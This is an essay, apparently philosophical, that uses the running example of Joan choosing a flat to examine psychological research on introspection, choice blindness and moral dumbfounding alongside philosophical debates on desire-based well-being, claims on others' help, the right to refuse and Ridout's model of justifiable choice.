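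Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them. They said they had been bad at finding these situations, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics objected to some of the statistical tests that Nisbett and his colleagues used, and argued that a reanalysis of one related study showed that people had some access to what had influenced them.

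Nisbett and Wilson also relied on earlier research into cognitive dissonance, including an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own views and then changed those views without noticing. The largest attempt by several laboratories to reproduce this kind of attitude change failed, as Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When replication fails*. This weakens part of Nisbett and Wilson's case, though the studies of stockings and word pairs don't depend on that research.

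### Defending a choice one did not make

The studies of stockings and word pairs compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

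Participants immediately noticed that the faces had been switched in only 13% of the 354 trials. Including those who mentioned it later raised the figure to no more than 26%. Johansson and his colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In the remaining trials, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

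Some of the explanations must have been false, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair. A few explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Most were too general to classify. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons, but it doesn't show how often they do when nobody has tricked them.

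The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people taste two jams or smell two teas, secretly switched the samples, and asked them to try their favourite again and explain the choice. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this work as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which many psychologists had cited but no research programme had extended.

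One worry is that people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), by researchers at the University of Tübingen, describes two experiments that strengthen the worry.

In one experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes displayed the photograph they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants objected to 56% of these switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet, they correctly identified 84%. The ten people who had never objected did just as well on this test as the others. Nine of the ten said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons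 for the wrong photograph. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong photograph appeared, even if they said nothing about it, which suggests surprise.

The test has a weakness. A person who learns that some pictures were switched might remember explaining one picture, see that she prefers the other, and work out that those two were switched. This can't explain all the results, since 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the switches before the researchers revealed them.

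The second experiment, which showed faces to 23 people, was less damaging to Johansson's conclusion. Participants objected to 60% of the switches, but later identified only 29% of those they had let pass. Many participants may not have noticed the rest. The Tübingen researchers also accept that people might keep quiet for different reasons when an experimenter uses a card trick. So some of Johansson's participants were probably playing along, and others may have changed their minds when they saw the second face, but these explanations are unlikely to account for all of them.

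People are also harder to fool about things they know or care about. The Tübingen researchers cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of switches between familiar brands of chocolate. In another, adults noticed almost every change to their answers about whether they had done things like cheating in an exam. If the agent handed Joan a lease for Elm Street, she would surely object. She is more likely to be wrong about which feature of the Mill Street flat attracted her, because she may never have formed a clear view on that.

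### Whether giving reasons improves a preference

Looking for reasons might help people choose better, even if they often get the reasons wrong. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) tested this in *Thinking Too Much*. They asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before all of them rated the jams. The ratings of students who hadn't written reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For those who had written reasons, the average was 0.11.

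Wilson and Schooler thought the students had focused on whatever was easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam was, and then adjusted their ratings to match. They found a similar effect when students chose between psychology courses.

Agreeing with experts may not make a preference better. If Joan enjoys the jam that the experts ranked last, a follower of Hume would say that she has made no mistake. Wilson and other colleagues (1993) avoided this problem in *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* by asking people later how they felt about their choice. They let female students choose a poster to take home, either a print of a painting by an artist such as Monet or a humorous picture of an animal. Only 5% of the students who chose without giving reasons took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of those who had first explained what they liked and disliked about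 each poster. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average.

The likely explanation is that people find it easier to say what is good about a funny caption than about a painting of water lilies. If Joan's friend makes her justify her choice of flat, she may start to favour the one with more cupboards. However, both samples were small, so these results deserve less confidence than they often get. The effect also depends on the person and the task. In other research, Wilson found that explaining their attitudes to a subject had less effect on people who knew a lot about it. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at estimating uncertain quantities.

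Giving reasons can also strengthen a preference that a person has been misled into thinking they had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked people to choose between pairs of faces, then presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen. When people saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

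This suggests that a person's reasons may come to support her preference even if they didn't produce it. If Joan tells her friend that she chose Mill Street for its quiet, she may begin to care more about quiet. Quiet would then be one of her reasons for wanting to live there, even if it wasn't when she first said so.

Explaining how a policy would work is a different task from saying why one wants it, and it once seemed to do more to moderate people's views. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how complex policies would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports attempts to replicate this with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people, which found no significant evidence of the key effects.

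### The custody problem

People may also look for reasons without anyone asking them to. In *Reason-Based Choice* (1993), the psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky argued that people often make difficult choices by looking for a reason to prefer one option. Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Shafir asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in most respects. Parent B had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems.

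Shafir asked some people which of two parents should have custody, and 64% chose Parent B. He asked others which parent should be denied custody, and 55% chose Parent B. These percentages add up to 119, but they should add up to about 100 if the wording made no difference, because anyone who would award custody to B would deny it to A. Parent B gave people more reasons than Parent A did, both to award custody and to deny it. Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons in favour of an option when they are choosing, and for reasons against it when they are rejecting.

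Two later studies didn't clearly reproduce the result. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and didn't find the effect. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave 1,026 people the same problem and seven others from Shafir's original paper. Two problems about lotteries showed the effect Shafir had predicted, two other problems showed the opposite effect, and four, including the custody problem, showed no clear effect.

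Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that people now read the descriptions differently. People who rated the parents' features in 2022 saw "average working hours" and "relatively stable social life" as clearly good, so Parent A was no longer neutral. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions with more suitable features, and the effect returned in both.

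| Study | People | Awarded custody to B | Denied custody to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Shafir and Cheek, second new version | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

Shafir and Cheek's reply is reasonable, but the ratings from the original study no longer exist, so nobody can check how much the meanings have changed. The new results also fit a rival explanation, favoured by Chandrashekar and his colleagues, that people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting something. Differences between the options would then matter more to people when they choose, so they would favour the option they find better overall more strongly when choosing than when rejecting. In both new versions people favoured Parent B overall,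 so this explanation also predicts a total above 100%.

On either explanation, the need for a reason makes people's preferences depend on how the question is framed. Joan may think mainly of the sunny balcony at the Elm Street flat when she asks herself which flat to take, but of the traffic outside when she asks which one to turn down. So she has reason to ask both questions, but this doesn't show that she would do better not to think about reasons at all.

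### Leaving the decision to unconscious thought

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues (2006) made a stronger case against deliberation in *On Making the Right Choice*. They gave students information about four imaginary cars, one of which had mostly good features. Some students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. When there were twelve facts about each car, about 60% of the distracted students chose the best one, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about the cars. Dijksterhuis concluded that people should think consciously about simple choices and leave complex ones to unconscious thought.

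Each group had only about 20 students. In a paper also called *On Making the Right Choice*, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that seemed most likely to produce the effect. The distracted participants did no better than those who had deliberated. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments and found that only studies with small samples had reported an advantage for unconscious thought. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence for it.

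This doesn't directly undermine the jam and poster studies, in which Wilson compared people who analysed their reasons with people who didn't. Dijksterhuis made a different claim, that people keep working on a problem while they are thinking about something else. But there is little evidence that Joan's unconscious mind would weigh the details better if she ignored them and slept on it.

### Judgements that people cannot defend

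Joan might run out of reasons to answer her friend's objections and still prefer Mill Street. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) studied something similar in *Moral Dumbfounding*, an unpublished manuscript that became influential. They interviewed 30 students about several stories, including one about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling. Julie and Mark use two kinds of contraception, tell no one, and feel closer afterwards.

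Most of the students said that this was wrong. If they mentioned the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and if they said that the siblings would be hurt, he reminded them that neither sibling was. Many gave up one reason after another but kept their judgement, and some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for arguments to defend them, as a lawyer defends a client.

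Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that the students had reasons which the interviewer refused to count. Most of Royzman's participants didn't believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that sex between siblings was wrong in itself. In a study of 53 people, hardly anyone was still dumbfounded once the researchers took these beliefs into account.

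The reply about harm is persuasive. Peter Railton compares the story to one about siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and survive. They acted recklessly, and the fact that nobody was hurt is no defence. Haidt's students may have been responding to the same kind of risk and been too flustered to say so.

The belief that incest is wrong in itself is harder to assess. A student who says this has reached the end of her chain of reasons, as Joan does when she says she wants quiet for its own sake. If a chain may end in a moral principle, the student isn't dumbfounded. But Haidt could say that "it's wrong in itself" only repeats the judgement he asked her to defend.

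Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have since tried to measure dumbfounding more carefully. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), they interviewed 31 people and then tested larger groups by computer. Some people admitted they had no reason, and others could only insist that the act was just wrong. In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), they objected that Royzman had counted anyone who agreed with a reason as having based a judgement on it. A person can agree with "it might cause harm" on a questionnaire even if it never occurred to her before. They therefore counted a reason only if people also mentioned it before seeing it on the questionnaire. In a second study, they checked whether people applied the same reason to other cases. Few people met all these conditions, and some of the rest were dumbfounded.

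Choice blindness gives McHugh's objection some support, since it shows how readily people accept reasons that didn't move them. But his test can miss tacit reasons, which people can't state and may not recognise when they appear in a different case. It would have classed the young Mark Twain as having no reason to think that killing the slave was wrong. The test can show that people keep moral judgements they can't defend, but not that nothing supports them.

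Later studies suggest that dumbfounding is fairly common but depends on the circumstances. McHugh and other colleagues (2023), in *Just Wrong? Or Just WEIRD?*, found it in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. In an experiment with 1,686 people, they also found that participants who had to keep something else in mind gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded. Those participants presumably had as many reasons as the others but were less able to produce them. Similarly, if Joan can't answer her friend's questions at the end of a long day, it may be only because she is tired.

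### Whether to demand a reason

These experiments suggest that Joan shouldn't have to give a reason to prove that her preference is sound. If she gives a good one, she may have worked it out after choosing, like the people who praised a face they had turned down. She may also have a reason that she can't state. The friend's demand might even change what she wants, by drawing her attention to whatever is easiest to describe.

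But this doesn't mean Joan should trust whatever preference she has. The people who preferred the stockings on the right had no good reason to, and would have wasted money if that pair had cost more. Someone who came to favour a policy because a researcher altered her questionnaire may feel quite sure of her opinion. Joan's preference and her explanation of it could both be mistaken, so showing that one is unreliable doesn't support the other.

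Her friend can still learn something by asking, if he treats her answer as a claim about the flat rather than a report on her mind. Suppose she says she prefers Mill Street because it is quiet. He may not be able to tell whether that is what attracted her, but he can listen in the bedroom at eleven at night. If he hears nothing, the quiet counts in the flat's favour, even if she thought of it only when he asked.

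## Which preferences count for a person's good and as claims on others

Suppose the two flats turn out to be equally quiet, and Joan still can't say why she wants the one in Mill Street. Living there might be good for her anyway, just because she wants to. According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. The theory is only about what is good for the person who has the desires, so it allows that a successful thief may benefit from his thefts.

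Much of the theory's appeal comes from the idea that a person must be able to care about what is good for her. It would be strange to insist that opera is good for someone if nothing about it appeals to her and nothing ever would. But people sometimes want things that seem pointless, and many philosophers doubt that getting them makes anyone better off.

### The man who counts blades of grass

The best-known example, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a man who wants to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose if he deliberated rationally. He also thought that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, which would explain why they usually prefer chess to draughts. The grass counter is an exception. He is intelligent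 and solves difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but he enjoys only counting grass.

Rawls considered a man who seems to enjoy only counting grass. He said that we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man is neurotic. But he concluded that if it really is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, then counting grass is good for him.

Later philosophers have used similar examples to argue the opposite. David Brink imagined someone devoted to collecting lint, and Richard Kraut imagined someone who tries to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut could not see why this would be worth the man's while. Bruckner (2016) points out in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that critics who borrow Rawls's grass counter ignore that Rawls used him to show that even counting grass could be good for someone.

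Rawls's example is more convincing because the man enjoys counting. If he found it as dull as most people would, and just felt driven to do it every morning, it would be much less clear that counting did him any good.

### Being able to say what one sees in a thing

Bruckner agrees that counting grass can be good for the man, but only if he could explain its appeal. Bruckner holds that satisfying a desire makes a person better off if and only if she could, if asked, give a true desirability characterisation of what she wants, in terms others can understand. The grass counter might say that counting is soothing, like walking on a beach, or that he loves discovering how much the blades differ.

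Bruckner applies the same condition to ordinary desires. If a woman wants to watch the sunset from her deck, it is enough for her to say that the colours are gorgeous. But if she can say only that her parents taught her to watch it and that it has become a habit, she has explained where her desire came from, not what is good about the sunset. In that case, Bruckner thinks that watching it does not benefit her. People rarely ask each other to explain such desires, but he thinks this is only because they can easily guess the answer.

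She doesn't need to have thought about the question before, and her listeners don't need to share her taste, but they must be able to understand its appeal from outside. A cult member who wants to drink poison because his leader told him to has not explained the appeal to anyone outside the cult. Someone who wants powdered rhino horn as a cure for impotence also hasn't given an adequate explanation, because it doesn't work. And a man who says he finds operating a jackhammer relaxing would have to explain how.

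If Joan's preference for Mill Street is brute, it fails Bruckner's test. She would benefit from having somewhere warm to sleep, but she could have that in Elm Street too. Getting the flat she prefers would not make her any better off.

Bruckner considers people who seem to benefit from getting what they want even though they can't explain it, such as a hungry baby who can't say what is good about milk. He replies that his account covers only normal adults, because what is good for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Getting enough exercise is good for a dog, for example, even though dogs don't explain their desires. He treats an adult who could never explain any of her desires the same way as the baby, and admits that he has no theory of what is good for either.

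Bruckner also discusses a heavy-metal fan who, when asked why he wants to listen to Iron Maiden, says only "I like it". Bruckner accepts this answer, even though it doesn't mention anything about the music such as the guitars, because the fan means that the music gives him pleasure, and everyone understands wanting to hear music for pleasure. But nearly anyone can say "I like it" about anything, so Bruckner doesn't always accept it. If a man says it about collecting goat hooves and means only that he feels drawn to them, he hasn't explained why he wants to collect them.

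The hardest case is a woman who wants to walk on the beach and can't say why. If we could watch her but not question her, we might notice that she also walks in parks and woods. If she had told people that those walks relax her, we could reasonably infer that the beach relaxes her too. But if we ask her and she can neither confirm nor deny this, Bruckner concludes that walking on the beach is not good for her.

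### Counting every desire, or only informed ones

Other philosophers who base well-being on desires don't require people to explain them. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the view that every desire counts. Each desire that the world satisfies adds its intensity to the value of a person's life, and each one that the world frustrates subtracts its intensity:

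value of a life = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

For example, suppose Joan wants the Mill Street flat with an intensity of 5 and gets it, and wants to finish her translation with an intensity of 8 and never does. She also has a wish, with an intensity of 0.1, that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, and it was. These three desires contribute 5 − 8 + 0.1 = −2.9 to the value of her life, whether or not she ever finds out what Napoleon's favourite colour was.

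Lukas's view can explain why pleasure isn't all that matters to people. A businessman may be happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact they all despise him. He wants real love and respect, not just the belief that he has them, so on this view his life is going badly in those ways.

But the view also implies that Napoleon's taste in colours can make Joan's life better. In Parfit's more serious example, he meets a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered. It seems implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Lukas accepts that it does, but says of one such case that it involves "just one measly desire" among a vast number, so it makes almost no difference.

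Bruckner objects that this reply won't work for someone who organises his whole life around counting grass. But that is the man Rawls described, and Rawls thought counting grass was good for him. Lukas can agree. A harder case for Lukas is a person who devotes all her energy to something she neither enjoys nor sees any point in.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton wanted to exclude some desires without asking whether people could explain them. Brandt counted only desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. The two tests can give different results. A fully informed Joan would know how every detective novel ends, so she might not want to read one, but she could still want the actual Joan to enjoy them. Bruckner notes that Railton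 may not have intended his test as a theory of welfare.

Both tests seem to give a sensible result about Joan's flat. Her desire for it doesn't count if she would lose it once she understood what the flat's lead pipes would do to her, but it does count if she would still have it after learning everything about both flats, even if she can't explain it.

Requiring desires to be informed doesn't exclude every odd one, though. Lukas points out that Parfit could be fully informed about the stranger and still want him to recover. Similarly, Bruckner argues that the grass counter isn't missing any facts, so he would still want to count grass whether or not he could say why it appealed to him.

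It is also unclear why a fully informed version of Joan should have any authority over her. Don Loeb argued that a fully informed version of a person would be too different from her for its wishes to determine what is good for her. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) sets a less demanding standard, counting preferences that a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if she doesn't know everything and isn't perfectly consistent.

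Barrett (2025) suggests in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it for her own sake. This excludes Parfit's desire that the stranger recover, since he wanted that for the stranger's sake. But it doesn't exclude the grass counter, who presumably wants to count grass for his own sake, or the woman on the beach.

### Whether a walk needs an explanation

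Bruckner's verdict on the woman at the beach is hard to believe. Suppose she used to tell people that the sea air relaxed her, but a small stroke has left her able to talk about everything except her walks. She still walks and comes home as relaxed as ever. On Bruckner's view, the walks are no longer good for her, although only her ability to describe them has changed. If a larger stroke then left her unable to explain any of her desires, his account would no longer apply to her, so it would no longer imply that the walks aren't good for her. It would be odd if losing more of her abilities could remove this objection to the walks.

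He considers the objection that what is good for a person has no obvious connection to what other people can understand. He replies in part that his condition fits our intuitions about pointless activities better than Lukas's view does. He also says that a desirability characterisation justifies a desire as well as explaining it. An explanation can be comprehensible even if nobody comprehends it, just as a paper can be publishable even if no journal has published it.

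But this reply makes the woman's ability to speak seem less important. If the walks relax her, and this would justify her wanting them, that justification exists whether or not she can express it.

We can also imagine a woman who goes to the beach every day but doesn't enjoy it, feel any calmer or feel attracted to it. Bruckner is probably right that her walks do nothing for her. But the natural explanation is that nothing about them appeals to her, not that she can't describe their appeal. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters for well-being. On this view, a woman who is attracted to the beach benefits from her walk even if she can't say what attracts her, and Quinn's radio man gains nothing by turning on radios.

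So being unable to explain a walk can't make it worthless to the walker. It may sometimes be a sign that the walk is worthless, but the sign is unreliable. In the experiments on choice blindness, people fluently explained choices they had never made, so a talkative person might pass Bruckner's test more easily than someone who benefits more from her walks. Asking for an explanation can also do harm. Bruckner imagines enjoying a dish of bull's testicles until someone asks him what he likes about it. He then thinks about what he is eating and feels disgusted. He considers losing the desire progress, but he also says he would have enjoyed the dish immensely, and the students who had to give reasons before choosing a poster ended up less satisfied with it.

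Preferences may instead be only evidence of what is good for people. Fumagalli describes Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson's view that a person's preferences are a reliable guide to her good if she is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do it. By this standard, an unexplained preference for the beach is good evidence if the woman has walked there a hundred times. Joan's preference for a flat she has seen once is weaker evidence, and a long explanation wouldn't necessarily make it stronger.

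Heathwood argues in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that philosophers can deny that desires give reasons and still accept a desire theory of well-being. He is replying to Scanlon, who argued against such theories in *What We Owe to Each Other* partly because he thought that desires hardly ever give reasons. If Joan would be better off in Mill Street because she wants to live there, her reason to take the flat could be that it would make her better off, not that she wants it. Her brother may then have a reason to help her get the flat, even if her preference is brute.

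### Asking for help

The strength of her brother's reason depends on more than how much she wants the flat. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) observed that nearly every theory of what is right needs a standard for comparing how an action affects different people. He called a standard subjective if it uses only those people's preferences, and objective otherwise. He argued that subjective standards give very counterintuitive results about how urgent people's claims are.

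Scanlon's example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If the strength of the man's claims depended only on his preferences, strangers would have at least as much reason to help him build the monument as to help him eat. Scanlon thought this was plainly wrong. He held that the strength of a person's claim to strangers' help depends on what he needs help with, and "need not be proportional to the importance he attaches to it".

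The man may be able to explain his preference. Most people can understand wanting to honour a god, even if they don't believe in one. So a preference can pass Bruckner's test and still give its holder only a weak claim on other people. And a starving man has a strong claim to food even if he is too ill to speak.

Scanlon was less sure why we should use an objective standard, because the reasons for doing so seemed to him inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, the argument that food is more urgent than a monument because people need food is circular if "need" just means that others ought to provide it. A better argument is that hunger interferes with almost anything a person might want to do, including building a monument, but this makes the urgency of food depend partly on people's preferences after all. Whoever decides which interests are urgent may also favour their own. A committee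 of atheists, for instance, might too easily decide that building a temple is no more urgent than a hobby.

Mike Konczal linked to the argument during a debate about whether welfare programmes should give people cash or goods such as food, and Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, called it very wrong. But the example shows only that the man has a stronger claim to help with food than with the monument, and the help could still come as cash. If he has a claim to £40 a week because he needs to eat, the state could give him £40 in cash without treating the monument as urgent. He might then spend it on stone for the monument and go hungry. Whether the state should allow this depends on how far people should be free to make choices that others think foolish.

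Suppose Joan asks her brother for £50 a month towards the rent in Mill Street. If she can't sleep where she lives now, she has a fairly strong claim. If she would be comfortable in Elm Street but loves Mill Street, her claim is weaker, however much she loves it. She may need to explain what is at stake, because her brother can't tell from the strength of her feeling whether she is losing sleep. But Scanlon's remark was about strangers, and brothers often help their sisters with something just because it matters to them.

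### Refusing

The man has a much stronger claim not to be hugged than to have other people build his monument, and he doesn't need a good reason to refuse a hug. If a colleague wants to hug Joan and she doesn't want him to, he must not do it. This is true even if she can't say why, would hardly mind the hug, and the colleague wants it far more than she wants to avoid it. Daystar Eld's essay about the ice-cream shop was right about such cases, because not wanting to is a sufficient reason to say no.

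If Joan had to give a good reason for refusing a hug, somebody would have to judge whether it was good enough. A colleague who found it weak could hug her anyway, so the decision would no longer be hers. Requests for help are different because they use someone else's time or money, which other people may need more. Somebody has to compare the claims, so it is reasonable to ask what each person needs.

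Strictly speaking, Joan's colleague must respect her refusal whatever she prefers. She might long to dance with someone but say no because she has a train to catch, and he must accept this even if he correctly guesses that she wants to dance. She may also hate having her teeth drilled and still agree to it. Not wanting something is enough to justify refusing it, but whether to refuse is up to her. If she freezes and says nothing, her colleague still has no permission to touch her.

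Some refusals do need a reason. Joan can't get out of repaying a loan by saying that she would rather not. The landlord who turns away applicants with foreign surnames needs a better reason than not wanting them as tenants, because they have a claim to fair treatment. People can refuse without a reason only when the matter is theirs alone to decide. A person's own body is the clearest example, though in an emergency a stranger may still grab Joan's arm to stop her stepping in front of a bus.

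### Choosing what one can justify

People who expect others to question their preferences may choose whatever they can defend. Sarah Ridout, an economist, describes how this could work in *A Model of Justification* (2020). In her model, a person has a true preference, but she also has in mind a set of preferences that a good and reasonable person might have. An option is justifiable if at least one of these acceptable preferences would rank it first among the options available. She then picks the justifiable option that she truly likes best. In symbols, if *A* is the set of available options and *M* is the set of acceptable preferences:

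1. *M*(*A*) = the options in *A* that at least one preference in *M* ranks first
2. her choice = the option in *M*(*A*) that her true preference ranks highest

One of Ridout's examples comes from an experiment in which people chose a room to watch a film in. Suppose that Ruth has up to three options:

- *a*: the first film, alone
- *b*: the second film, alone
- *d*: the first film, in a room with a stranger who uses a wheelchair

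Ruth likes the first film more, but above all she wants to avoid the stranger. Her true preference is therefore *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *d*. She thinks that a decent person could like either film, but that nobody decent would avoid the stranger when the same film was showing in both rooms. So every acceptable preference ranks *d* above *a*, which leaves three possibilities:

- *d* ≻ *a* ≻ *b*
- *d* ≻ *b* ≻ *a*
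- *b* ≻ *d* ≻ *a*

We can now work out what she will choose:

| Options available | Justifiable options | Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b*, *d* | *b*, *d* | *b* |
| *a*, *d* | *d* | *d* |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *b*, *d* | *b* |

Ruth chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *d*, and *d* over *a*, so her choices form a cycle. She also switches from *a* to *b* when *d* is added to the first pair, even though she doesn't choose *d*. Her true preference is the same throughout and only the available excuses change, so anyone who took her choices to show her preferences would wrongly conclude that she was inconsistent. She can say that she chose *b* over *d* to see the second film, but she has no excuse for sitting alone when the same film is showing in both rooms.

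Like Maurice, Ruth could say that she had more than three options, because watching a film alone is different when it means snubbing someone. On this description her preferences are consistent, but one of them is a wish not to be seen snubbing people.

In the experiment Melvin Snyder and his colleagues published in 1979, people typically chose the empty room when the films were different but not when they were the same. This fits Ridout's model but doesn't prove that any one person made circular choices. In *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2021), Ridout notes that a group of people with varying but ordinary preferences could have produced the same results. She also points out that people who know someone will see all their choices may keep those choices consistent to hide what they want. She therefore suggests asking each person to make only one choice and comparing the results across many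 people.

An extra option can also take away an excuse for selfishness. Ridout describes a selfish person who wants an even chance of winning $10 for herself. If the alternative is a certain $6 for charity, she can take the $10 gamble and say she enjoys risk. If the alternative is a one-in-four chance of $24 for charity, she can take the $10 gamble and say she dislikes long odds. But if all three options are available, neither excuse works, because someone who enjoyed risk would choose the $24 gamble for charity and someone who disliked it would choose the certain $6. She may then have to give to charity to avoid looking selfish.

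If Ridout's model is right, a group that considers only preferences its members can explain may learn more about which explanations it accepts than about what its members want. Suppose Joan badly wants a flat on Mill Street but can't explain why, and the two friends she will live with consider only rent, noise and distance from work. If Mill Street is a few pounds cheaper than Elm Street, she can argue for it, and her friends will think she cares about money. If Elm Street is very slightly better on all three points, she has no argument they would accept, so she agrees to it, and her friends may never find out that she gave up something she badly wanted to save them a few pounds. If they let her say that she wants Mill Street very much and can't explain why, they can take her preference into account, though they might worry that she is exaggerating and don't have to give in.

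Requiring reasons can also fail to exclude the preferences a group most wants to keep out. In a study by Michael Norton and his colleagues, people chose between a man and a woman for a job traditionally done by men. When the man had more education and the woman had more experience, people tended to choose the man and cite his education. When the qualifications were swapped, they still tended to choose the man, but cited his experience. They denied that his sex had influenced them. Each explanation was acceptable on its own, so the bias was visible only when the two cases were compared.

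A hiring committee could avoid some of this by agreeing how to weigh education against experience before seeing any applications. Only one ranking of the candidates would then be acceptable, so in Ridout's model, a member who preferred to hire men could act on that preference only when two candidates tied.

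## Choosing which outcomes an agent should pursue

Joan can treat most of her preferences as fixed when she chooses a flat, but other decisions would change them. Suppose she is wondering whether to have a child. She likes quiet mornings and long hours at her desk, and at the moment she would rather remain childless. But some of her friends felt the same way, had children, and now can't imagine wanting anything else.

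In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that Joan can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul calls such experiences transformative because they teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also change her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests that tasting Vegemite for the first time probably teaches a person what it tastes like without changing her core preferences.

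People often decide under uncertainty by giving each possible outcome a value, multiplying it by its probability and adding up the results. But the value of having a child depends largely on what it would be like for Joan, which Paul thinks she can't know in advance, so it isn't rational for her to decide for or against a child based on how she imagines it. In a passage from her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul rejects only the method of imagining the outcomes and ranking them on that basis. She doesn't conclude that nobody can ever make this decision rationally. Rushton adds that people can't escape the problem by avoiding new experiences, since someone who does so from her early twenties will also be a different person by middle age.

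Joan may know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who brought up a much younger brother has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that parenthood may then not be transformative for that person, which protects Paul's claim but makes it apply to fewer people. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can often estimate how much they would like a new experience from its resemblance to familiar ones. They also imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that whoever looks is relying on other people's verdicts and not on what the experience would be like for her, so the choice isn't authentically her own. But Joan often reads novels because friends recommend them, and this doesn't make her choices any less her own.

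Joan will find it harder to know whether her friends' experience applies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Sarah Moss in which half of the women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50%. Joan may likewise differ from her friends in some way that matters.

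### Weighing present and future preferences

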